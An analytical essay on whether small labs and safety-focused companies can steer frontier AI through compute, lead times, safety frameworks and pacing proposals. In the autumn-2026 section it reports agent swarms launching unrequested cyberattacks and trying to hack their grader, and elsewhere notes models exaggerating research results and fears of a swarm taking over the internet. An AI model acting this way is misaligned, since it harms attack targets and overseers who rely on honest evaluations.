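Revenue from inference also helps to pay for research. If Anthropic earns up to $50 million from a megawatt that costs $10 million to $15 million, it can spend the difference on training its next model. This is less clearly true of OpenAI. Dylan Patel thought it might become profitable in the third quarter of 2026, but The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put its adjusted operating loss for that quarter at $10.9 billion.

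A harder problem for a small laboratory is knowing which of its ideas are good. Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would find the next transformer. Researchers had come to rely on the transformer because it kept working as they tested it with increasing computing power. Sutskever agreed with this history but said that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and everyone else that an idea worked. Eight months later he took Nvidia's deal and said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Perhaps the ideas had passed their small-scale tests, or perhaps those tests had not shown whether the ideas worked. Either way, the laboratory with the best-known bet on ideas needed a chipmaker's help for its next step.

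In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives figures that support both sides. He writes that better algorithms have contributed more to recent capability gains than extra computing power has. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

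By a rough calculation, SSI could afford that dozens of times over. Suppose a modern chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. Then 10,000 chips would need 20 megawatts and would finish 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt for a year, that would cost about $60 million to $95 million.

Better algorithms can also make up for a large disadvantage in hardware. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold each year. A laboratory with a twentieth of its rival's computing power would therefore match its rival if its algorithms were about 20 months ahead (6^(20/12) ≈ 20).

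But a small laboratory has to find those algorithms first. Researchers find better algorithms largely by trying many candidates, most of which fail. This takes computing power, which Kaplan also called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The final training run in the calculation above would cost less than 2% of what OpenAI is estimated to spend on experiments in a year. So a small group could afford to use the right algorithm if it had it, but would be at a severe disadvantage if it had to search for it in the usual way.

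The size of a small organisation's disadvantage depends on whether the next important idea is like the transformer, which a few people could test with little computing power, or is a collection of hundreds of small improvements that only work together at scale. Steven Byrnes's forecast of superintelligence from a single gaming chip assumes the first kind, while Hanson's picture of many small improvements fits the second. Sutskever said that computing power becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone works within the same paradigm, so his case for SSI holds only if it has found a different one. He would not say what it was, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Secrecy also hurts small laboratories, which used to get most of their algorithms free from other people's papers and fall further behind as the large companies publish less.

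### How long is a lead in 2026?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which makes it possible to put a rough number on a lead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, and the previous record, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. Epoch AI had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead was

5 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.36 years, or about 4.3 months.

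Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, also reported that the two were level on this index, but that OpenAI's model was three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 4.3 months is the time the whole field would have taken to gain 5 points at its earlier pace. If progress speeds up to 28 points a year, that time falls to about two months. The eight days is only the gap between two announcements, and OpenAI had presumably been developing GPT-6.2 Astra for months before Anthropic released its model.

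Unreleased models make the gap between announcements even less informative. Release dates also depend partly on governments. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. Suppose two companies develop equally capable models on these invented dates.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
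| Has the model internally | 1 March | 1 July |
| Holds it back for | 5 months | 1 month |
| Releases it | 1 August | 1 August |

Company A is four months ahead, but the public sees a tie. If A had held its model back for one month and B for five, A would have appeared to be eight months ahead. In general,

gap between releases = true lead + rival's delay − leader's delay

and outsiders usually know only the first of these four quantities. A tie in public is therefore compatible with a real lead of several months in either direction. Nor can the formula place SSI anywhere, because SSI has released nothing. FutureSearch guesses that it will have a model of frontier quality around June 2030.

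Developers have begun to publish another measure, pretraining loss, which covers models before their release. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published its record in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic followed with its own curve on 4 December. Loss is better for tracking one company over time than for comparing two. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which, as Kaplan explains, models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. OpenAI also measured its loss on its own code, which other companies do not have.

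Even a lead of 4.3 months is far short of the two years that Yudkowsky thought adequate. A company that was 4.3 months ahead and needed three months to act would have less than six weeks for extra safety work. Secret models might make the true lead longer, but a small organisation would start with a twentieth of the leaders' computing power and would need a lead several times longer than the leaders have over each other.

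### Would a secret insight stay exclusive?

A single insight that nobody else had could in principle bring such a lead, but others can reach the same result quickly, as two companies showed in October 2026. Each published a separate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that any method of solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Computer scientists had relied on it for more than twenty years. OpenAI published its AI's refutation on 26 October. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

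If one company had kept its discovery secret, another would probably have made it soon afterwards. Companies that train similar models on similar material, and give them similar problems, should expect similar discoveries. But this discovery was easy to repeat because everyone knew the question and a computer could check the answer. If a company finds a better way for machines to learn, its rivals may not have thought of looking for it, and they would need expensive experiments to confirm that it works.

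Suppose, as a simple model, that four rivals each have a 10% chance per month of finding the secret independently. The chance that it lasts six months is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. If each rival's chance is only 2% a month, the secret lasts six months with probability 0.98²⁴, or about 62%, and a full year with probability 0.98⁴⁸, or about 38%. A secret's value therefore depends heavily on small differences in how obvious the idea is. The model overstates how long the small group could keep its secret, because it leaves out theft, gossip and staff who change jobs, as Gross did.

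Continual learning, a system's ability to keep learning after its training ends, is the most likely candidate for SSI's secret. Sutskever stressed it in his interview, and Globes repeated rumours that SSI's model could update itself as it reads. If this is SSI's idea, the company has competition. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that somebody would solve it in a satisfying way in 2026. Such predictions are easy to make, and Anthropic may have been wrong about how hard the problem is, but SSI can hardly count on its rivals to ignore it.

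### When AI does the research

Having a small staff might matter less if AI could do most of the research. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, found that the research abilities of publicly available models were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

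Suppose that a laboratory's research output is proportional to √(labour × computing power). A small laboratory with 50 researchers and 0.25 gigawatts would then produce about 1/45 as much as a large one with 5,000 researchers and 5 gigawatts, because it has a hundredth of the labour and a twentieth of the computing power (√(1/100 × 1/20) ≈ 1/45).

If AI does all the work, the amount of labour depends on how many copies of the AI each laboratory can run. The small laboratory then has a twentieth of its rival's labour as well as a twentieth of its computing power, so its output rises to 1/20 of its rival's, which more than halves its disadvantage. If it had the same 5 gigawatts as its rival, automation would raise its output from a tenth of the rival's to the same level. Automated research therefore lets a few people compete with thousands if they have as much computing power, but helps them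 much less without it.

The formula assumes that both laboratories use equally good AI. But a small laboratory has to rent the models that large companies release, and those companies can use better models before releasing them. If Anthropic's progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year on Epoch AI's scale and a small rival stays at 14, the rival falls another 14 points behind every year. Renting good models would reduce that gap somewhat, but the rival would be renting them from a competitor.

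The formula also leaves out the quality of ideas, which is SSI's main hope. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gives that hope some support. It tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

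METR's estimate and Epoch AI's experiment are consistent if AI speeds up work that people have already defined but is still poor at finding new directions. In that case, a few unusually original researchers could still matter a great deal, and AI could carry out more of the work that follows from their ideas. But the experiment tested only one task, with budgets far smaller than a large company's, and by November both companies had released stronger models. If models learn to find new directions, the advantage will pass from the people with the best ideas to those who can run the most copies of the best model. A handful of leaders and researchers might then direct several gigawatts of AI labour, but they would be much more likely to work at Anthropic or OpenAI than at a laboratory with 50 staff.

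## Can a safety-focused company at the frontier make its rivals follow?

Anthropic's founders hoped that competing with other companies would change how those companies build AI. Dario Amodei calls this a race to the top. If it works, Anthropic does not need the two-year lead that Yudkowsky thought adequate, because its rivals will choose to be more careful. It might need a lead of only a few months, or no lead at all.

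### How the race to the top would work

In his second essay on the subject, Amodei describes several ways one company can raise standards at the others. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented recruits, so rivals copy the practices to compete for staff. Pressure from customers and the press sometimes leads rivals to copy them too. Its published risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry.

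He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. In a footnote, he adds that a company that isn't leading can still push its rivals to improve, though it has less influence. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence is worth speeding up the field.

Techniques do spread between rival companies. In October 2023 Anthropic published a method that uses a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a language model's internal activity into understandable features. By the following summer, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published larger versions. But independent researchers had posted the same basic method a few weeks before Anthropic did, so it would probably have spread anyway, perhaps more slowly. Copying it also took few resources and gave the rivals a better research tool.

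Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. When a recruit accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

This is the company's own account, and Amodei does not name a practice, a rival or a date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice they care little about, which may lead the company they rejected to overestimate how much recruits value it. That mistake would usually do good, but a company that adopted a practice to please recruits might drop it on learning that they didn't care.

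Rivals' records could confirm Amodei's account. The best evidence would be dated notes of why candidates declined offers, followed by internal discussions citing those reasons, and then a change that had some downside for the company. If the account is right, practices that candidates mentioned should also spread faster than similar ones they didn't mention. If rivals adopted six of ten practices that candidates had mentioned and five of ten that nobody had, recruitment would explain only about one of the six adoptions. Most of these records belong to the rivals, who have little reason to publish them.

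### The spread of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Other leading developers followed, and several have since rewritten their policies.

| Company | First framework | An important promise | A later revision |
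|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | February 2026: drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals, and adds regular risk reports |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Release no model whose remaining risk is above "medium" | April 2025: stops tracking persuasion as a risk, and may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
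| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Test for dangerous levels of ability and plan protections for each | September 2025: adds harmful manipulation and models that might resist shutdown |

Meta published a framework in February 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in the same month.

The order of events fits Amodei's theory, but other pressures could have produced it. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea of such policies and promoted it to the whole industry. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI said in October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, that it was writing a policy of this kind, so it may have started before then. Google DeepMind published its framework days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised to produce one, and the February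 2025 frameworks arrived around the deadline for that promise. Anthropic probably made the frameworks arrive sooner and look more alike, but nobody can say by how much.

The frameworks contained substantive commitments. OpenAI and Meta, for instance, both said they would stop developing a model if they judged its risk critical and could not reduce it. But each company decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and each can rewrite its policy.

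The revisions of 2025 and 2026 are harder for the theory to explain. OpenAI made part of its caution depend on what its rivals did, and ten months later Anthropic did something similar. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In this case the less careful companies had led the more careful one to weaken its commitments. The Next Web lists the weakened pledge among several reversals in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic also withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown and then released the model anyway. Such reversals give rivals less reason to match the leader's promises, because the leader may withdraw them.

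The frameworks may have had more influence as drafts for law. One hope behind them was that legislators would find it easier to require a practice the industry already accepted, even if the companies' own promises were not firm. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the change and give its reasons. The law now binds Anthropic's rivals regardless of what they think of the company. Anthropic supported the bill, but so did many other groups, so it can claim only part of the credit.

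### The autumn of 2026

In the summer of 2026, employees of several rival developers signed an open letter asking for the ability to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, Kaplan and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did senior people at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

A series of accidents then made the idea more urgent. In the most serious, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading them. Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorised actions. The company stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).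 But OpenAI had disclosed a pause first, and Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to do so.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them, but that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

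He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded within a day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which committed xAI to nothing. Altman publicly promised to accept a burden, in direct response to Anthropic's promise. His reply is the most clearly dated case of a rival following Anthropic.

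Even so, Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said that more focus on safety would require sacrifices, but that they were worth making to maintain confidence in American AI companies. OpenAI therefore had its own reasons to act after its agents' attacks. Amodei was under pressure too. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had resigned days before his essay and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". The essay probably had more effect on the timing and form of OpenAI's promise than on its general direction.

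Amodei's second step is also harder to achieve by setting an example. Competitors who agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law, so he asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let them discuss safety. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the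 White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay. In it, Anthropic's rivals accepted a version of his first step, the part of his plan that would burden them least, but the signatories did not agree to slow down. Basu sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

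In November OpenAI took the lead on a different measure, and Anthropic followed. When Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss, he also proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Anthropic released its own loss curve, which Kaplan described as "responding in kind". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge that such limits would help but that companies could game them, and that other ways of pacing would work better.

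In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

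### What a six-week delay is worth

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, reached a very different conclusion. Its model puts the resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, who thinks this is slightly too low. Six weeks is 42 days, so the ratio is

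2 ÷ 42 ≈ 5% to 3 ÷ 42 ≈ 7%.

The figure is so low because Anthropic has delayed a training run but has not stopped its research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, which the run can use when it starts in January. The main loss is the help the new model would have given researchers if it had arrived six weeks sooner. If, for illustration, the new model made research 6% faster, Anthropic would lose 0.06 × 42 ≈ 2.5 days of progress by getting it 42 days later.

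The 14-day wait could do more because it applies to every new frontier model, even though it sounds weaker. The forecasters assume in their estimates that developers keep to a waiting period throughout the takeoff.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
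| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting slows a company fairly little because its researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Even the 60-day wait would add much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

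Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors. The gap is also consistent with a fear of being overtaken if Anthropic waits alone. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

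The six-week pause could help a great deal even if it barely delays dangerous AI, if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is doing so. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. That may be true if Anthropic lied outright, but a whistleblower would have little to report if the pause merely coincided with a gap in the pretraining schedule.

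### Does a careful competitor speed up the race?

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to build superintelligence sooner as well as to be more responsible. He also thinks that the standard Anthropic treats as the "top" is "still woefully inadequate". Because Amodei admits that a company can also influence its rivals without leading, Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's influence on safety justifies speeding up the race.

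Other critics go further and say that safety-minded founders have mainly accelerated AI. OpenAI's founders started a competitor to Google, which had bought DeepMind, because they worried that Google would dominate the field. Several of Anthropic's founders worked on the early GPT models at OpenAI, which showed the industry how much it could gain from scale. They then started another competitor, and SSI became a third. On this view, no later safety work could make up for the lost time.

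Anthropic's defenders reply that other companies would have built powerful AI anyway. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, put illustrative numbers on the argument: perhaps an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic gets there quickly, and 60% if somebody else does. Suppose that Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.68,

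compared with 0.60 if Anthropic stays out. Competing adds 8 percentage points. But if Anthropic's presence speeds up the race enough to lower everyone's chance by more than 8 points, it does more harm than good. The two sides disagree about the size of that second number, and nobody has measured it.

Anthropic has also tried holding back a model. It trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but kept it for research. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race, and Anthropic released Claude four months later. Holding Claude back may have postponed the race by a few months, but hardly anyone outside the company knew about the decision at the time, so rivals could not follow its example.

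Dave Karpf is more concerned with who sets the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals when they get in its way, which is a reasonable worry given that it rewrote its safety policy in 2026. He also thinks monitoring works in banking only because the government requires it and can impose huge fines.

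Amodei's second essay, published ten weeks later, answers part of this. It proposes that the government have the power to block a model's release and its training or use inside a company. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei on state laws and liability. A power to block training would most restrict whichever company is ahead, so it is hard to argue that the proposal simply favours Anthropic. A rule can also be good even if Anthropic benefits from it. But until a legislature passes something similar, Anthropic can change its mind about everything it has offered, as Karpf fears.

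The AI Futures Project criticises Amodei for asking for too little. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. His group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right, a company would not have enough leverage even if all its American rivals copied it.

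### OpenAI and the limits of formal control

OpenAI had already tried to combine a safety mission with a place at the frontier. Altman, Musk, Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

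OpenAI's promise addressed the danger that a careful company, by competing, makes everyone hurry. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough for the promise to apply, and it has never stopped competing. It also needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could pay investors a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

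On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do so, and its members had no duty to make money for investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many employees held shares they expected to sell at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

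Reuters reported that during the crisis OpenAI's board asked Amodei to replace Altman and to consider merging the company with Anthropic. He declined both. A merger would have come closer than anything before it to the cooperation OpenAI's charter describes.

The board formally controlled the company, but the company's value lay in its staff and in the computing power that Microsoft supplied, and both could go elsewhere. Perhaps another board could have won. This one gave almost no public explanation and did not say that Altman had created a safety risk, so employees who cared about safety had little reason to support it. Still, any board that wants to stop a profitable project has to persuade the people who would otherwise rebuild it at another company.

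### A safety-focused company on the stock market

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made this problem much larger. ABC News reported that the company sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each. The new shareholders cannot simply outvote the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but OpenAI's directors were defeated without a shareholder vote. Anthropic also depends on staff who could leave, many of whom own its shares, and on suppliers of computing power who expect it to keep growing.

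Evidence of how investors react to caution is limited. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before Amodei announced the training delay. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. That rise added roughly $130 billion to Anthropic's market value. Investors may value a careful reputation. They may also have agreed with the AI Futures Project that the delay would set Anthropic back only a few days. If so, their reaction is weak evidence of how they would respond to a delay that let a rival overtake it.

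Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Less than two weeks later, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it still had to please its funders. Even so, OpenAI had publicly set a more cautious example on when to go public, and Anthropic did not follow it.

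Anthropic could hardly have gained its present influence without this growth. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the heads of two rivals answered almost at once, and the White House invited him to sign the accord. MIRI had been asking for more caution for far longer without getting that kind of response. But the same growth means that each week Anthropic holds back a better model now costs it far more revenue than it did in 2022.

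Anthropic has so far given up real money over particular limits, as in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it has taken only small steps to slow its own progress. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the training delay if its security and alignment are still not good enough in January. By then a rival may be selling a better model, and a longer delay would cost Anthropic much more than the first six weeks did.

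## How much can an organisation that builds no frontier AI change?

A nonprofit that sells no AI loses no revenue when it calls for a pause. But it also has no model to withhold, so it can change AI development only through other people, such as researchers, executives, officials and voters. MIRI spent most of its first two decades trying to reach researchers, and since 2023 has mainly tried to reach governments and the public. METR, the evaluator that estimated Anthropic's rate of progress, relies on what it can learn about AI companies' systems.

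### Ideas and people

The alignment problem is the best documented case of an idea that spread from a small organisation. Open Philanthropy traced MIRI's detailed public writing on the problem back to 2001, when Open Philanthropy believed very few others were paying it much attention. Other people had already warned about dangerous AI, but MIRI generally went into more detail about what could go wrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, modern alignment research grew out of Yudkowsky's work. Many of today's most prominent researchers say his writings helped draw them to the field.

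MIRI also helped start other groups. It gave substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, and to SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers. Yudkowsky's blog posts led to LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers still publish first. Paul Christiano, who collaborated with MIRI early in his career, later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

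Without MIRI, somebody else would probably have raised the alignment problem eventually. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about runaway machine intelligence in 1965, Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on the subject at Berkeley in 2016. So MIRI mostly got the problem raised sooner, perhaps by several years.

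The value of a head start depends on what people did with it. Suppose ten people worked on alignment for ten years because of MIRI. If today's field has 1,000 people, it does the same 100 person-years of work in about five weeks. The head start therefore matters little for the amount of research done, but it matters much more if those early years determined who joined the field and what they thought the problem was.

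Alignment might also have had more academic support if Russell or somebody like him had introduced it, though it might have arrived ten years later. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, another AI researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel when somebody tries to recruit them to a religion.

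### Influence in the wrong direction

An argument that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity also implies that controlling it would be enormously valuable. MIRI began in 2000 aiming to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and changed course after Yudkowsky realised that such AI would not automatically share human values. Many people who heard the later warnings decided to build AI themselves.

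Some early advocates of AI safety also helped to fund the companies that build frontier AI. MIRI co-founded an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Around the time of the 2010 summit, Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, a major MIRI donor who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, another MIRI donor, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. Open Philanthropy, which had taken up AI risk partly because of MIRI, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

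Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman's claim needs the same scrutiny as any claim of success, especially since he was needling a critic. DeepMind might have found another investor without Yudkowsky's introduction. Large companies were competing for neural network researchers after AlexNet's success in 2012, so the race would probably have started within a few years anyway. But DeepMind's rise prompted the founding of OpenAI, which produced Anthropic, so if the introduction sped up DeepMind, it may have sped up the other two. Altman's evidence is of the same kind as the later citations of Yudkowsky that are used to credit MIRI with starting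 the alignment field, so anyone who accepts those should take his evidence seriously too.

Christiano's career shows that one person can influence both safety work and the development of frontier AI. Besides starting the organisation that produced METR, he led research at OpenAI in 2017 on training AI from people's judgements of its behaviour. The research was meant as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

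Transformer describes how company leaders now use the warnings to argue that, because AI could be catastrophic, they must build it quickly before somebody less responsible does. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the safety movement's recruits went to work in the companies as well as in universities, think tanks and government. Some of them have surely made those companies more careful, but MIRI did not set out to supply staff to companies racing to build AI. MIRI says of its first two decades that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency".

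### MIRI's turn to advocacy

By December 2020, Nate Soares thought that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". ChatGPT and GPT-4 made powerful AI seem closer, and the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In 2023 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research, a change it explained in a strategy update in January 2024. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not go that far, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

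MIRI wrote that such policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. One staff member disagreed with the new priorities, because they thought MIRI was better at research than at politics and expected more from persuading scientific advisers and company leaders than from seeking major regulation within one to three years. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics but succeed in putting people off technical research. The second part looks wrong so far, since Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

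The campaign's most easily traced result, and one of its smallest, was a set of questions at a White House press briefing. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to the questions. Hardly anyone would have asked them without the article, but it probably had almost no influence on what the government did.

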